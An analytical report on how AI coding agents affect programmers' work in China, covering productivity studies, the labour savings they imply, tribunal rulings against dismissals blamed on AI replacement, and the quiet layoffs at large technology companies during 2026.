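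Written instructions also leave out what the writer didn't think to mention. The same article describes music streaming platforms that believed AI could sort songs and dismissed the contractors who did it. The remaining employees ended up doing the sorting instead, and questions that used to take five minutes to answer took half a day.

### Ranking staff by token use

Managers who had paid for AI tools wanted to know whether their staff used them, and token counts were easy to obtain. Reuters reported in 2026 that managers in China were ranking employees by token use.

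The practice also existed outside China. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on a dashboard at Meta, the owner of Facebook, that ranked employees by the tokens they used. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top-ranked employee averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that employee's usage could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

An agent uses more tokens when the code base is badly organised or the programmer's request is vague. An agent that fails a test ten times uses far more than one that gets the code right on the first try, and a programmer who fixes a fault by deleting 200 unnecessary lines may use hardly any. Token counts also don't measure whether the code works. If a low place in a ranking of token use could hurt a programmer's career, the obvious response is to leave an agent running on something pointless.

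In He and colleagues' data, average monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about a twentyfold increase. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so the token cost of each one increased more than tenfold. A manager who looked only at token use would have greatly overestimated the increase in output.

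Rewarding token use can also be expensive for a company with thin margins. Rising token costs were one reason Wu Qiong's employer was losing money. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has argued for counting "daily active agents" instead of tokens, according to Caixin Global (2026). But that still measures activity, and Baidu has a commercial interest in the measure because it sells agents.

### How much labour the tools can save

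The number of programmers a company can do without depends on how much of their time they spend coding and how much faster AI makes that part. Let *s* be the share of working time that goes on coding and *k* the number of times faster coding becomes. A piece of work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) for everything else plus *s*/*k* for the coding. Output per person therefore rises by the factor

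1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If programmers spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes coding five times faster, their work takes 68% as long as before (0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68), so each person produces 47% more. A company can then produce the same amount with 32% fewer people, or keep everyone if demand for its software grows by 47%.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding becomes faster by | Output per person | People needed for the same output |
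|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 1.19 | 16% fewer |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.19 | 16% fewer |
| 40% | 2 times | 1.25 | 20% fewer |
| 40% | 5 times | 1.47 | 32% fewer |
| 40% | without limit | 1.67 | 40% fewer |
| 70% | 5 times | 2.27 | 56% fewer |

The second row corresponds to Tencent's claim, since cutting coding time by 40% makes coding 1.67 times faster. If Tencent's programmers spend 40% of their time coding, the gain is only 19%, even though AI helps write over half of the new code. The table also suggests that speeding up coding further will save little more labour in a job that consists mostly of other tasks. Even instant coding would leave 60% of the work, so larger savings would require AI to take over some of those tasks too.

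The formula assumes that AI adds no work elsewhere, which is optimistic. If reviewing took 15% of the time before, and AI-written code needs twice as much reviewing, the total in the main example rises from 0.68 to 0.83. The company can then do without 17% of its programmers instead of 32%.

Demand is the other uncertainty. The software industry's revenue would take about four years to rise by 47% at its 2024 growth rate of 10%. Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand, because cheaper programming could lead customers to order more software at lower prices. The internet platforms, which had stopped growing, had less new work to give programmers whose time AI had freed.

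In November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that if the company reorganised its teams and workflows around AI, its existing businesses could run with fewer people. Ideally, he said, the other employees would support those businesses or move to new ones, according to Caixin's *T早报｜Anthropic IPO发行定价83美元/股* (2026). He also said that the reorganisation was at a very early stage. Smaller companies with no new businesses to staff have fewer alternatives to layoffs.

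### What studies of developers have found

Estimates of the real gain vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. The review concluded that AI assistants can help, but that no simple claim holds in every setting.

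The early trials tested tools that completed code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, developers with an AI assistant finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. In the other, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, productivity rose 26% on average, mostly among junior developers. A Chinese study from the same period, by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and the Bank for International Settlements, found that programmers with Ant's assistant produced 55% more code, though more code is not necessarily more useful software. Du and colleagues report that junior staff again gained most.

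The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study and 4% less for the new recruits, but both ranges of uncertainty include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely to be the ones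 where AI helped most. The older finding of a slowdown is therefore a poor guide to 2026, but METR's newer data can't establish the size of the gain.

Two larger studies cover the agents of 2026, though neither assigned the tools at random. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or a similar Microsoft agent in the week of 5 January. They estimated what these engineers would have produced without an agent from the output of engineers who never used either tool. Over nearly four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with a likely range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the effect did not clearly fade. However, enthusiastic engineers may have adopted the tools just as they were becoming more productive for other reasons, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of the agents.

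He and colleagues studied 28 months of data on 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is smaller, a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% increase could be due to chance. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

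The company also offered unusually favorable conditions for AI, paying for the tools with no limit on tokens. The researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Many Chinese companies were adopting AI to save money, so they may well have gained less.

If pull requests were a fair measure of output, 19% fewer people could produce the same output based on the Microsoft result, and 32% fewer based on He and colleagues' main estimate. But a pull request can contain a valuable feature or a trivial one. He and colleagues found that the additional requests were larger than before and included many new features, which is evidence against developers simply splitting their work to reach the target.

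### Whether the code is good enough

Software teams need new code to do more than pass tests. The American company Cognition, which makes a coding agent, launched a benchmark in June 2026 that measures whether the person in charge of a project would merge an AI-written change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argue that models can already write correct code but that it is still unclear whether they can write good code.

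In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent receives a real open-source repository and a description of one hard problem, and works alone in an isolated computing environment. Its change must pass tests it has not seen and meet criteria written by the project's maintainer, such as not breaking other features and following the project's conventions.

Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October. In November, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A company that merged such a model's changes without checking them would be taking a considerable risk. But the benchmark's problems are hard and the agent gets no help, whereas a programmer at work can correct it along the way. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well agents do routine jobs such as adding a field to a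 form. It also doesn't directly show what Alibaba's programmers could do in November, since the company had banned Anthropic's models four months earlier.

### Which tasks go first

AI first took over work that is quick to check. Ant's assistant could turn a screenshot of an app into code for its front end (the part users see) in minutes, a job that used to take half a day. By 2024, 40% of Baidu's programmers regularly used AI to write unit tests, each of which checks one small part of a program. Microsoft's developers mention the same kinds of work: repetitive tests, prototypes and the standard code that connects one part of a system to another. Much routine mid-level programming is similar, because thousands of earlier programs contain something close to the right answer and a test soon shows whether the new version works.

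The effect of AI also depends on the age of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Programmers who maintain old systems at banks or factories may therefore be safer from layoffs for a while than those who build new apps.

Finding out what a customer needs is harder to hand over to agents, because the customer often doesn't know until someone asks the right questions. Bad choices about architecture, meaning how the parts of a system fit together, can take months to show up, so no test catches them quickly. When a payment system fails, the company needs a person who understands it and can take responsibility for the failure.

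He and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether code review will remain a human task, as is often expected. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which suggests no sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming difficult to maintain.

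Programmers also face competition from colleagues in other jobs. An intern at a Chinese technology company told Caixin Global that product managers, who decide what a product should do, now had to learn AI coding tools and submit code themselves. A product manager who can build a simple feature no longer has to wait for a programmer.

Studies disagree about whether junior or senior programmers gain more from AI. The early trials found the largest gains among junior developers, while a study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. One Microsoft developer thought that agents suited experienced people best, because they know how to divide up a task and can tell when the result is wrong. If so, agents should weaken one argument for replacing programmers at 35, since judgement now matters more and the stamina to type code until nine in the evening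 matters less. However, experienced programmers still cost more, and a company needs fewer of them if each one can supervise several agents. Juniors used to learn the trade by doing the routine tasks that agents now do best.

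## Rulings on dismissing workers replaced by AI, late 2025 to May 2026

A Chinese employer that needs fewer programmers can end a programmer's contract only with that person's agreement or on a ground in the Labour Contract Law. No ground specifically covers dismissing an individual because AI can do the job, so some employers cited a more general one, a "major change in objective circumstances". Tribunals in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou rejected this argument in three cases that became public between December 2025 and May 2026. The rulings make it more expensive to dismiss a worker replaced by AI, but employers still have several other ways to cut the job.

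### Grounds for dismissal

These employers relied on Article 40(3) of the law, which China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* gives in Chinese and English. It applies only if the objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have changed greatly, the change makes the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer can then dismiss the worker with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, and must also pay severance.

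The article does not define "objective circumstances". Beijing's High People's Court and the city's arbitration commission issued joint guidance on the term in April 2024. Under that guidance, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains, the parties must have been unable to foresee the change when they signed the contract, and the change must either prevent them from carrying out the main terms or make the contract so costly or unfair that it loses its purpose. 北京日报's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025) gives the typical examples: natural disasters, and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or switch to other products.

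Article 41 covers mass layoffs, in which a company needs to cut at least 20 people or at least 10% of its staff. The company must explain the situation to the union or to all employees 30 days in advance, listen to their opinions and report its plan to the labour authority. It must give priority to keeping employees who have long or open-ended contracts and those who are sole earners with children or elderly relatives to support. If it hires again within six months, it must notify the people it laid off and prefer them to other candidates under equal conditions.

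Reuters' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* states that companies must seek government approval for job cuts above 10% of their workforce. But the text of Article 41 only requires a company to report its plan, and doesn't give the authority power to reject it. The rule also applies to cuts of 20 or more people, which is only 0.2% of the workforce at a company with 10,000 employees. A labour bureau may still be able to delay or discourage a plan informally, and managers could experience that as a need for approval.

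Article 41 also allows layoffs when a company introduces a "major technological updating" and still has too many staff after amending their contracts. A company that replaces 30 programmers with coding agents therefore has a possible legal ground that a company replacing one programmer lacks, but it must tell its staff and local officials about the plan a month ahead. None of the three cases was decided under Article 41, so they don't settle whether a coding agent counts as a major technological change.

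### What a dismissal costs

Article 47 sets ordinary severance, known as N, at one month's pay for each year of service. A partial year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's pay. A month's pay is the worker's average monthly pay over the previous 12 months. For anyone who earns more than three times the local average wage, a month's pay is capped at three times that average, and severance covers no more than 12 years of service.

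An unlawfully dismissed worker can demand the job back under Article 48. If the worker doesn't want it or can no longer return to it, the employer owes double severance (2N) under Article 87.

Suppose two programmers have each worked eight years for a company in a city where the average wage is 12,000 yuan a month. The cap is then 36,000 yuan. One programmer earns 30,000 yuan a month and the other earns 50,000.

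| | Programmer earning 30,000 yuan | Programmer earning 50,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay that counts for severance | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| N (lawful dismissal with notice) | 240,000 | 288,000 |
| N+1 (lawful dismissal without notice) | 270,000 | 338,000 |
| 2N (unlawful dismissal) | 480,000 | 576,000 |
| 2N in months of actual pay | 16 | 11.5 |

The cap in Article 47 covers only severance, so the extra month in N+1 is at full pay. The cap makes high earners relatively cheap to dismiss, and dismissing them also saves a company the most.

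If the company loses a case against the programmer earning 30,000 yuan a month, it pays 210,000 yuan, or seven months' pay, more than N+1. If an agent could do all of that programmer's work, the company would recover the difference in little more than seven months, depending on what it spent on AI. Double severance may therefore delay a replacement, but it won't make one unprofitable for long.

### The three cases

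The Beijing case concerned a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year, citing a major change in objective circumstances. Liu won double severance in arbitration, and the company then lost in two courts, according to Taylor Wessing. Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

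The tribunals found that the company had adopted AI on its own initiative to keep up with the market. They held that it should have expected such adjustments as a normal business risk, and that dismissing Liu shifted that risk onto him. The company also couldn't show that it had discussed changing his contract. Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, from a news aggregator, puts the award at 791,815 yuan. This figure may be unreliable, because with about 15 and a half years of service it implies monthly pay of some 25,500 yuan, which seems high for collecting data by hand.

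The worker in the Hangzhou case, surnamed Zhou, had a job closer to software development. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes him as a quality assurance supervisor who joined a technology company in November 2022 on 25,000 yuan a month. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy. When language models took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan.

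Zhou won in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in Yuhang District Court, then lost its appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026. The appeal court found that replacement by AI was not a major change, though a merger or relocation can be. It also found that the company hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

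*Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan. This was probably on top of the 311,695 yuan, since Zhou would otherwise have won less than the company had offered. Neither sum fits his stated length of service. He had worked there for less than three years when the company sued, so at 25,000 yuan a month, N would be at most 75,000 yuan and 2N at most 150,000. Together, the two sums would fit about eleven years of service, so the tribunals may have counted earlier work for a related employer.

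A graphic designer surnamed Wei had worked for a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when it abolished his post and created a broader one for designers who handle whole projects. The company argued that AI could do his old work. It paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 instead of notice. Nansha District Court awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, roughly a second N, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. Wang dates the case to 2024. The court released a detailed account only in June 2026.

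Judge Chen Shiyuan explained the reasoning in 工人日报's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026). The new post showed that the company still needed designers. The company couldn't prove that it had offered Wei training, or that it had offered him the new post orally, as it claimed. It could show only that it had negotiated with him about money.

### The employers' argument from competition

All three decisions rest on the argument that an employer chooses whether to adopt AI and should expect technology to change. By contrast, an employer neither chooses nor can plan for a flood or a new law that closes its factory.

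Employers can reply that competition leaves them no choice. If rivals can produce the same software with 30% fewer people, a company that keeps its whole team has higher costs and may lose customers. Adopting AI is then about as voluntary as matching a competitor's prices. The Beijing panel partly accepted this argument, describing the map company's use of AI as a response to market competition, but it still treated the consequences as the company's own risk.

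The panel's reading of the law is more convincing. Companies make most cost cuts because of competition, so if competitive pressure were enough, Article 40(3) would permit almost any dismissal. Employers would then have little reason to follow the slower procedure in Article 41. A company that has to adopt AI also does not necessarily have to dismiss a particular person. Wei's employer, for example, could have used AI for routine graphics and trained him for the new post.

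The AI Plus programme looks like weak support for an employer's claim that objective circumstances have changed. The policy changes that Beijing's guidance treats as objective circumstances are ones that force a company to move or to stop or switch production, and AI Plus is voluntary for companies.

The claim that employers should have foreseen the change is harder to defend in Liu's case than in Zhou's. Under the Beijing guidance, foreseeability depends on what the parties could have expected when they signed the contract. A company that hired someone to collect map data in 2009 could expect technology to improve, but hardly an AI system that would make the whole department unnecessary. The panel avoided this problem by treating all technological change as foreseeable. Zhou's employer had a much weaker case for calling the change unforeseeable, since it hired him in late 2022 to check the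 output of language models.

Judge Chen said that replacement by AI could still count as a major change if, in a particular industry and job, it was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. To prove that a contract had become impossible to perform, an employer would also have to show that the job's function had disappeared permanently and that neither training nor a transfer could help.

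Few programmers' jobs would meet that test in 2026, because agents still need people to direct them. Better agents could strengthen an employer's case, but their progress also makes the change easier to foresee. A company that hires a programmer in 2026 could hardly argue five years later that AI was unforeseeable. Employers therefore have the strongest case for dismissing people they hired long ago, who can also claim the most severance.

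Each employer also failed to negotiate adequately. The Beijing and Guangzhou companies couldn't prove that they had discussed another job, and the Hangzhou company offered one at much lower pay. The employers would probably have lost even if the tribunals had accepted AI as a major change. A case in which the company could document an offer of retraining and a similar job at similar pay would better test whether AI counts as a major change.

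### Job cuts outside the rulings

Contractors benefit least from these decisions. A technology company that replaces contractors with AI agents has no employment contract with them to break. The firm that employs them did not choose to adopt AI, so it could argue more plausibly than the map company that the change was beyond its control.

A licensed agency employs dispatched workers and sends them to work for a client. By law, the agency must give them contracts of at least two years and pay them at least the local minimum wage between assignments. A programmer used to earning several times that much may well resign, and an ordinary resignation brings no severance.

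An employer can also wait for a fixed-term contract to expire. It then needs no special ground for ending the employment and owes severance of N. But a worker who has completed ten years of service or two consecutive fixed-term contracts can normally insist on an open-ended contract, so waiting works best with recent hires, many of whom are probably young.

The employer and worker can also end a contract by agreement at any time under Article 36, and the employer owes N if it proposed this. A company might offer N+1 for a quick signature. For the programmer on 30,000 yuan, that is 210,000 yuan less than 2N, but the money arrives soon and without the risk of losing a case, so someone with a mortgage could reasonably accept.

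Other employers may instead cite incompetence as the reason for dismissal. Under Article 40(2), a company can dismiss someone who remains unable to do the job after training or a transfer. A manager who already ranks programmers by token use could try to use a low ranking as evidence of incompetence. The company would have to defend that evidence if the programmer sued.

The technology news outlet Digitimes reported in June 2026, citing executives, that China had moved in late 2025 to bar companies from giving AI as a reason for layoffs. Officials had reportedly told companies to justify any cuts as unrelated to AI. If the executives are right, the policy could make the rulings harder for workers to use, because a worker whose dismissal letter mentions only weak sales must first show that AI played a part.

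Many workers may also never bring a claim. They have to go through arbitration before they can sue (Caixin, *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, 2026). Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year (新浪网, *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗*, 2026), and Wei went through arbitration and two courts for about four months' pay. Workers also need documents that the company may control. Chen advised them to save evidence of the reorganisation, the loss of their post and any negotiations (赵, *岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, 2026).

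A company can take these obstacles into account. If it pays N+1 to dismiss ten programmers like the one earning 30,000 yuan a month, and two sue and win, the rulings cost it an extra 420,000 yuan. That averages 42,000 yuan per dismissal, or about six weeks' pay.

In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, said that Chinese law protects employees somewhat more than German or American law does. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, said in the same report that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its laws rigorously. Both can be true, because strict rules on dismissal mainly help people who have the means to insist on them. Workers who win still need a new job, which Zhou, at 35, may struggle to find.

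All three workers sought money. A worker can ask for their job back under Article 48, but if the company has closed the department, a court may well find reinstatement impossible and award 2N instead.

### How much weight the cases carry

Precedent does not bind Chinese courts. The Beijing and Hangzhou decisions are "typical cases", like the ten on overtime from 2021, but they were published by a city labour bureau and an intermediate court rather than by national institutions. They probably have the most influence in their own cities. A district judge in Hangzhou, for example, knows how the intermediate court is likely to decide an appeal.

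The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes the Hangzhou designation as a signal that the ruling should serve as a model. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, called the case "precedent-setting" and said people were now far more willing to use the law. "Precedent-setting" overstates the ruling's formal status, but its practical effect could still be considerable. Tribunals in three large cities reached the same result under the same national law, so company lawyers elsewhere would have good reason to advise against citing AI as the ground for dismissing an individual employee.

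These three victories can't show how often workers win, because officials and courts chose which rulings to publicise. The government wanted to reassure workers at the time, and officials and courts had little reason to promote a ruling for an employer. The cases are good evidence of what the authorities want employers to believe, but weaker evidence of how an ordinary claim will end.

The courts also differ in how much they restrict these dismissals. According to Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court said in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally lay off workers or cut their pay because of technological progress. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* (Pak, 2026) reports a narrower statement by the judge in that case, Shi Guoqiang, who said on television that bringing in AI to reduce costs is not automatically a ground for ending a contract.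 Chen's test in Guangzhou is closer to Shi's position, and an employer whose old jobs really had disappeared could try to meet it.

National legislation could settle the difference. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) describes growing calls for a comprehensive legal framework as technology disputes of many kinds reach the courts. The State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive legislation, and its employment guidelines that October addressed advance notice to workers.

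## Small, unannounced layoffs at technology companies, March to July 2026

Between March and July 2026, several large Chinese technology companies cut jobs without announcing it. In these "quiet layoffs", they ended contracts, negotiated departures a few at a time and left vacancies unfilled. Workers often blamed AI. The companies mostly said nothing or described the changes as routine.

### What workers told Reuters

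In Reuters' investigation *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, published on 10 June 2026, nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising described small-scale layoffs at companies that wanted savings from AI without attracting government scrutiny.

One of them, Liu, was a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou. She withheld her full name and the company's name. Her employer ordered staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, and began dismissing contractors in March. It also started hiring fewer graduates. Liu didn't know how many people the company had dismissed, but she thought OpenClaw could completely take over most people's tasks once they had written their workflows into it.

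It is hard to tell what role OpenClaw played, because it only spread widely in China that month and the company had little time to learn what it could do before the dismissals began. Managers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, relied on tools they already had, or planned the cuts for other reasons.

An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division told Reuters that AI had already led to job cuts in parts of the company. The engineer expected the company to shed more jobs through gradual cuts and by not replacing people who leave, rather than in a single mass layoff. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment.

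A senior manager at a large financial technology company said that every big technology company in China was restructuring and that AI had largely replaced marketing and front-end jobs. One manager is unlikely to know what every competitor is doing. The claim about front-end jobs is more plausible, since coding tools were already good at front-end work.

The same manager said private companies would have to "make room for some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs that could cause social instability. If so, some companies were keeping workers they thought they didn't need, and managers believed AI could save more labour than the job losses of 2026 suggest. Those companies could cut more jobs if official pressure eased.

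He Shujing, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, expected AI to reduce hiring but thought large companies would be cautious about direct job cuts. The State Council and the labour ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. Most of the workers' employers are unnamed, so outsiders can't compare these accounts with company records.

### Meituan and the rumour about product roles

By late May, people were sharing chat screenshots on Chinese social media with claims that Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June and make deep cuts in other departments. Meituan quickly denied this. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post on 27 June that a friend had asked one employee whether he had survived the latest round of layoffs. "I don't know whether it will be me next," the employee replied. Company insiders and recruiters also told Chen that Baidu and Xiaomi had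 been trimming their teams.

Meituan was cutting jobs, though no later report supports the figure of half. Employees quoted in Caixin's *美团回应多业务线集中裁员* (2026), published on 10 July, said layoffs had begun in early May in several departments, including the core businesses of group buying and instant retail. Those dismissed received N+1 in severance. One employee said 20% of his team had lost their jobs and 60% had moved to other departments. He described his team as outside the core business, so its losses may have been unusually heavy.

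Meituan replied that fewer than 2,000 employees had "actually left" in two months, or less than 1.8% of the 112,123 people it employed in 2025. The English version, Caixin Global's *Meituan Cuts Jobs After Costly Instant Retail Price War* (2026), describes the same people as laid off. If the figure covers everyone who left for any reason, the annual rate is at most about 11%, which could be ordinary turnover. If it covers only layoffs, it leaves out people who left for other reasons. The figure probably also excludes contractors, and a small share of the whole workforce could still be a large share of the product and engineering teams.

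Meituan also had an obvious reason to save money. It lost 23.4 billion yuan in 2025 after a profit of 35.8 billion in 2024, according to the news site ifeng's technology desk in *美团回应大比例裁员* (2026). The English Caixin report's headline links the cuts to a price war over fast delivery. None of the employees Caixin quoted mentioned AI as the reason.

### Xiaomi and Baidu

Xiaomi, which makes phones, home appliances and cars, laid people off in batches from March. Employees told Caixin that the cuts affected research and development, testing, product and marketing jobs (*小米分批持续裁员 涉及手机、汽车等多个业务部门*, 2026). In one Beijing employee's department, managers began discussing departures with staff in April, and most of those affected left in June with N+1 severance. Xiaomi acknowledged "normal" adjustments to its teams but denied any large-scale layoffs.

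The Beijing employee said the department had to cut its labour costs by 20%, which doesn't necessarily mean cutting 20% of its staff. For example, a department with ten people earning 50,000 yuan a month and 40 earning 25,000 could meet that target by dismissing six of the higher-paid group or twelve of the lower-paid group. A cost target therefore gives managers a reason to dismiss senior staff, and makes the cut look smaller when measured by headcount.

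Xiaomi's published figures run only to the end of March, so they don't yet cover the June departures. In the first quarter, its full-time workforce fell by 537, to 55,994, while its research and development staff grew by 591, according to 周慧 (2026), in *小米被曝裁员，雷军抓啥啥爆不抓就“拉胯”？*. That means other jobs fell by 1,128. The growth in research and development staff is hard to reconcile with AI replacing engineers across the company at that point.

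Weak phone sales explain much of the pressure on Xiaomi. Its first-quarter profit fell 57%, and its phone shipments in China fell 21.7% in the second quarter, according to Huxiu's *小米的“满分答卷”，和一场仍在继续的裁员* (2026). Huxiu dates the start of the layoffs to late 2025, earlier than the employees who spoke to Caixin did, and connects some of them to slower expansion of Xiaomi's shops. In March, a former Xiaomi executive, Wang Teng, predicted a wave of layoffs across the industry as memory chips became more expensive.

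Baidu's largest reported cuts came before the spread of OpenClaw. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025) reports reductions of 10% to 25% across business lines and nearly 30% in some departments, with severance of up to N+3.5. Large internet companies had already been cutting staff for some time in the name of "cost reduction and efficiency", according to *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (Xu and Zhang, 2025). Baidu's smaller cuts in 2026 may have continued the same programme.

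Baidu's advertising business was also in decline, with online marketing revenue down 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *不怪Robin不努力* (刘, 2026). In the third quarter, Baidu's core AI revenue rose 37% to 13.2 billion yuan, but its total general business revenue rose only 1% to 25 billion, according to *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a sponsored article about Baidu on Caixin's website. Revenue from the rest of the general business must therefore have fallen by about a fifth.

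A company in this position may dismiss people from its advertising business and hire others to build AI products. AI is then part of the reason for the layoffs, even if it can't do any of the lost jobs. Workers and reporters often use "AI layoffs" for both these layoffs and those in which AI takes over the work, but only the second kind is displacement.

### ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com

Two later rumours also involved cutting staff by half. In September, ByteDance denied having halved a team that worked on its AI assistant, Doubao. According to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026), the team had fewer than 50 people, a reorganisation affected 11 of them, and three left the company. Some of the team's functions moved to other teams.

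In November, a person close to Tencent denied that the company planned to dismiss half its workforce. TechNode's *Source close to Tencent denies rumor of 50% layoffs* (2026) reports that the rumour followed a staff meeting at which managers had described roughly half of employees making existing businesses more efficient and the other half exploring AI products. Executives had also called for fewer layers of management. A listener worried about layoffs could easily have mistaken this division of work for a plan to cut half the staff.

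Company denials deserve some suspicion, but ByteDance's is easier to check because it gave exact numbers, which its own employees could contradict. The two cases show how a real reorganisation can start a rumour of mass dismissal. Such rumours spread more easily when companies don't announce cuts, because employees have no official figure to compare with what they hear.

The evidence about JD.com is much weaker. IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026), citing the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror, reports that the company was planning about 12,000 job cuts. Fortune gave the same number for JD.com's planned layoffs in April 2019. The figure may be seven years old, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a cut in 2026 without a better source.

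### How companies reduce staff quietly

Contractors are the easiest people to cut, because the staffing firm has to find them another client or negotiate their departure. They may also be more exposed to AI than the employees they work with. An outsourcing agreement usually has to describe the work and how to check it, and an AI agent needs much the same information.

Yet contractors could become more common in the long run. Li Qiang, a vice president of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, predicted in Caixin Global that companies might eventually keep only 40% of their core staff as full-time employees and rely more on flexible labour. A company unsure how much AI can do has good reason to prefer workers it can hire and dismiss quickly. The contractors dismissed in 2026 could later compete for similar work on shorter assignments.

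Leaving vacancies unfilled takes longer but requires no dismissals. If 15% of a 100-person team leaves each year and the company replaces nobody, 85 people remain after one year and about 72 after two. PulseAugur's *China's tech giants quietly cut jobs amid AI pivot and economic pressures*, a summary of Kinling Lo's article in Rest of World, quotes a technology worker who described "constant churn". Where turnover is constant, colleagues may take months to notice that the company isn't replacing people who leave. The method works less well in a weak job market, because people with few alternatives quit less often.

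Hiring fewer graduates is even harder to see, since nobody loses a job. Liu's employer hired fewer graduates while it dismissed contractors. Reuters reported that a record 12.7 million university graduates faced lower starting pay and fewer openings in 2026. Citibank estimated that AI put 13.6% of workers in their 20s at high risk of displacement, compared with 9.6% of all workers. These estimates don't show how many people have lost work. A company that hires fewer graduates saves money now but risks having too few experienced programmers later.

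Recent recruits are cheap to dismiss as well. A graduate who joined in the summer of 2024 and was dismissed two years later would receive only about three months' pay under N+1. According to 周慧, an essay posted on Xiaomi's internal messaging system on 24 June accused the company of treating graduate recruits roughly during its layoffs. Its unidentified author, the only source for the accusation, claimed to be a former employee hired from university in 2024. Xiaomi soon removed the essay and had not responded to it by mid-July.

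Companies can also merge several roles into one. In Baidu's department for digital humans (computer-generated presenters), a request used to pass through product managers, designers, developers and testers. With the company's BiuBiuAgent, one employee can now handle some requests from start to finish. In the sponsored article, Baidu highlights a new graduate who finished in one day work that had previously taken people in five roles at least ten days.

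That example is far from typical even within the department, where average delivery time fell by 28.8%. Baidu vice president Chen Yang said at an event in November that research and development output per person had risen 40% across the company and that more than two-thirds of people in non-technical jobs wrote code, according to 紫牛新闻's *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026). A 40% gain would let Baidu produce the same output with 29% fewer developers. Baidu hasn't said that it cut its teams by that much, and it has a commercial interest in praising the technology because it sells it.

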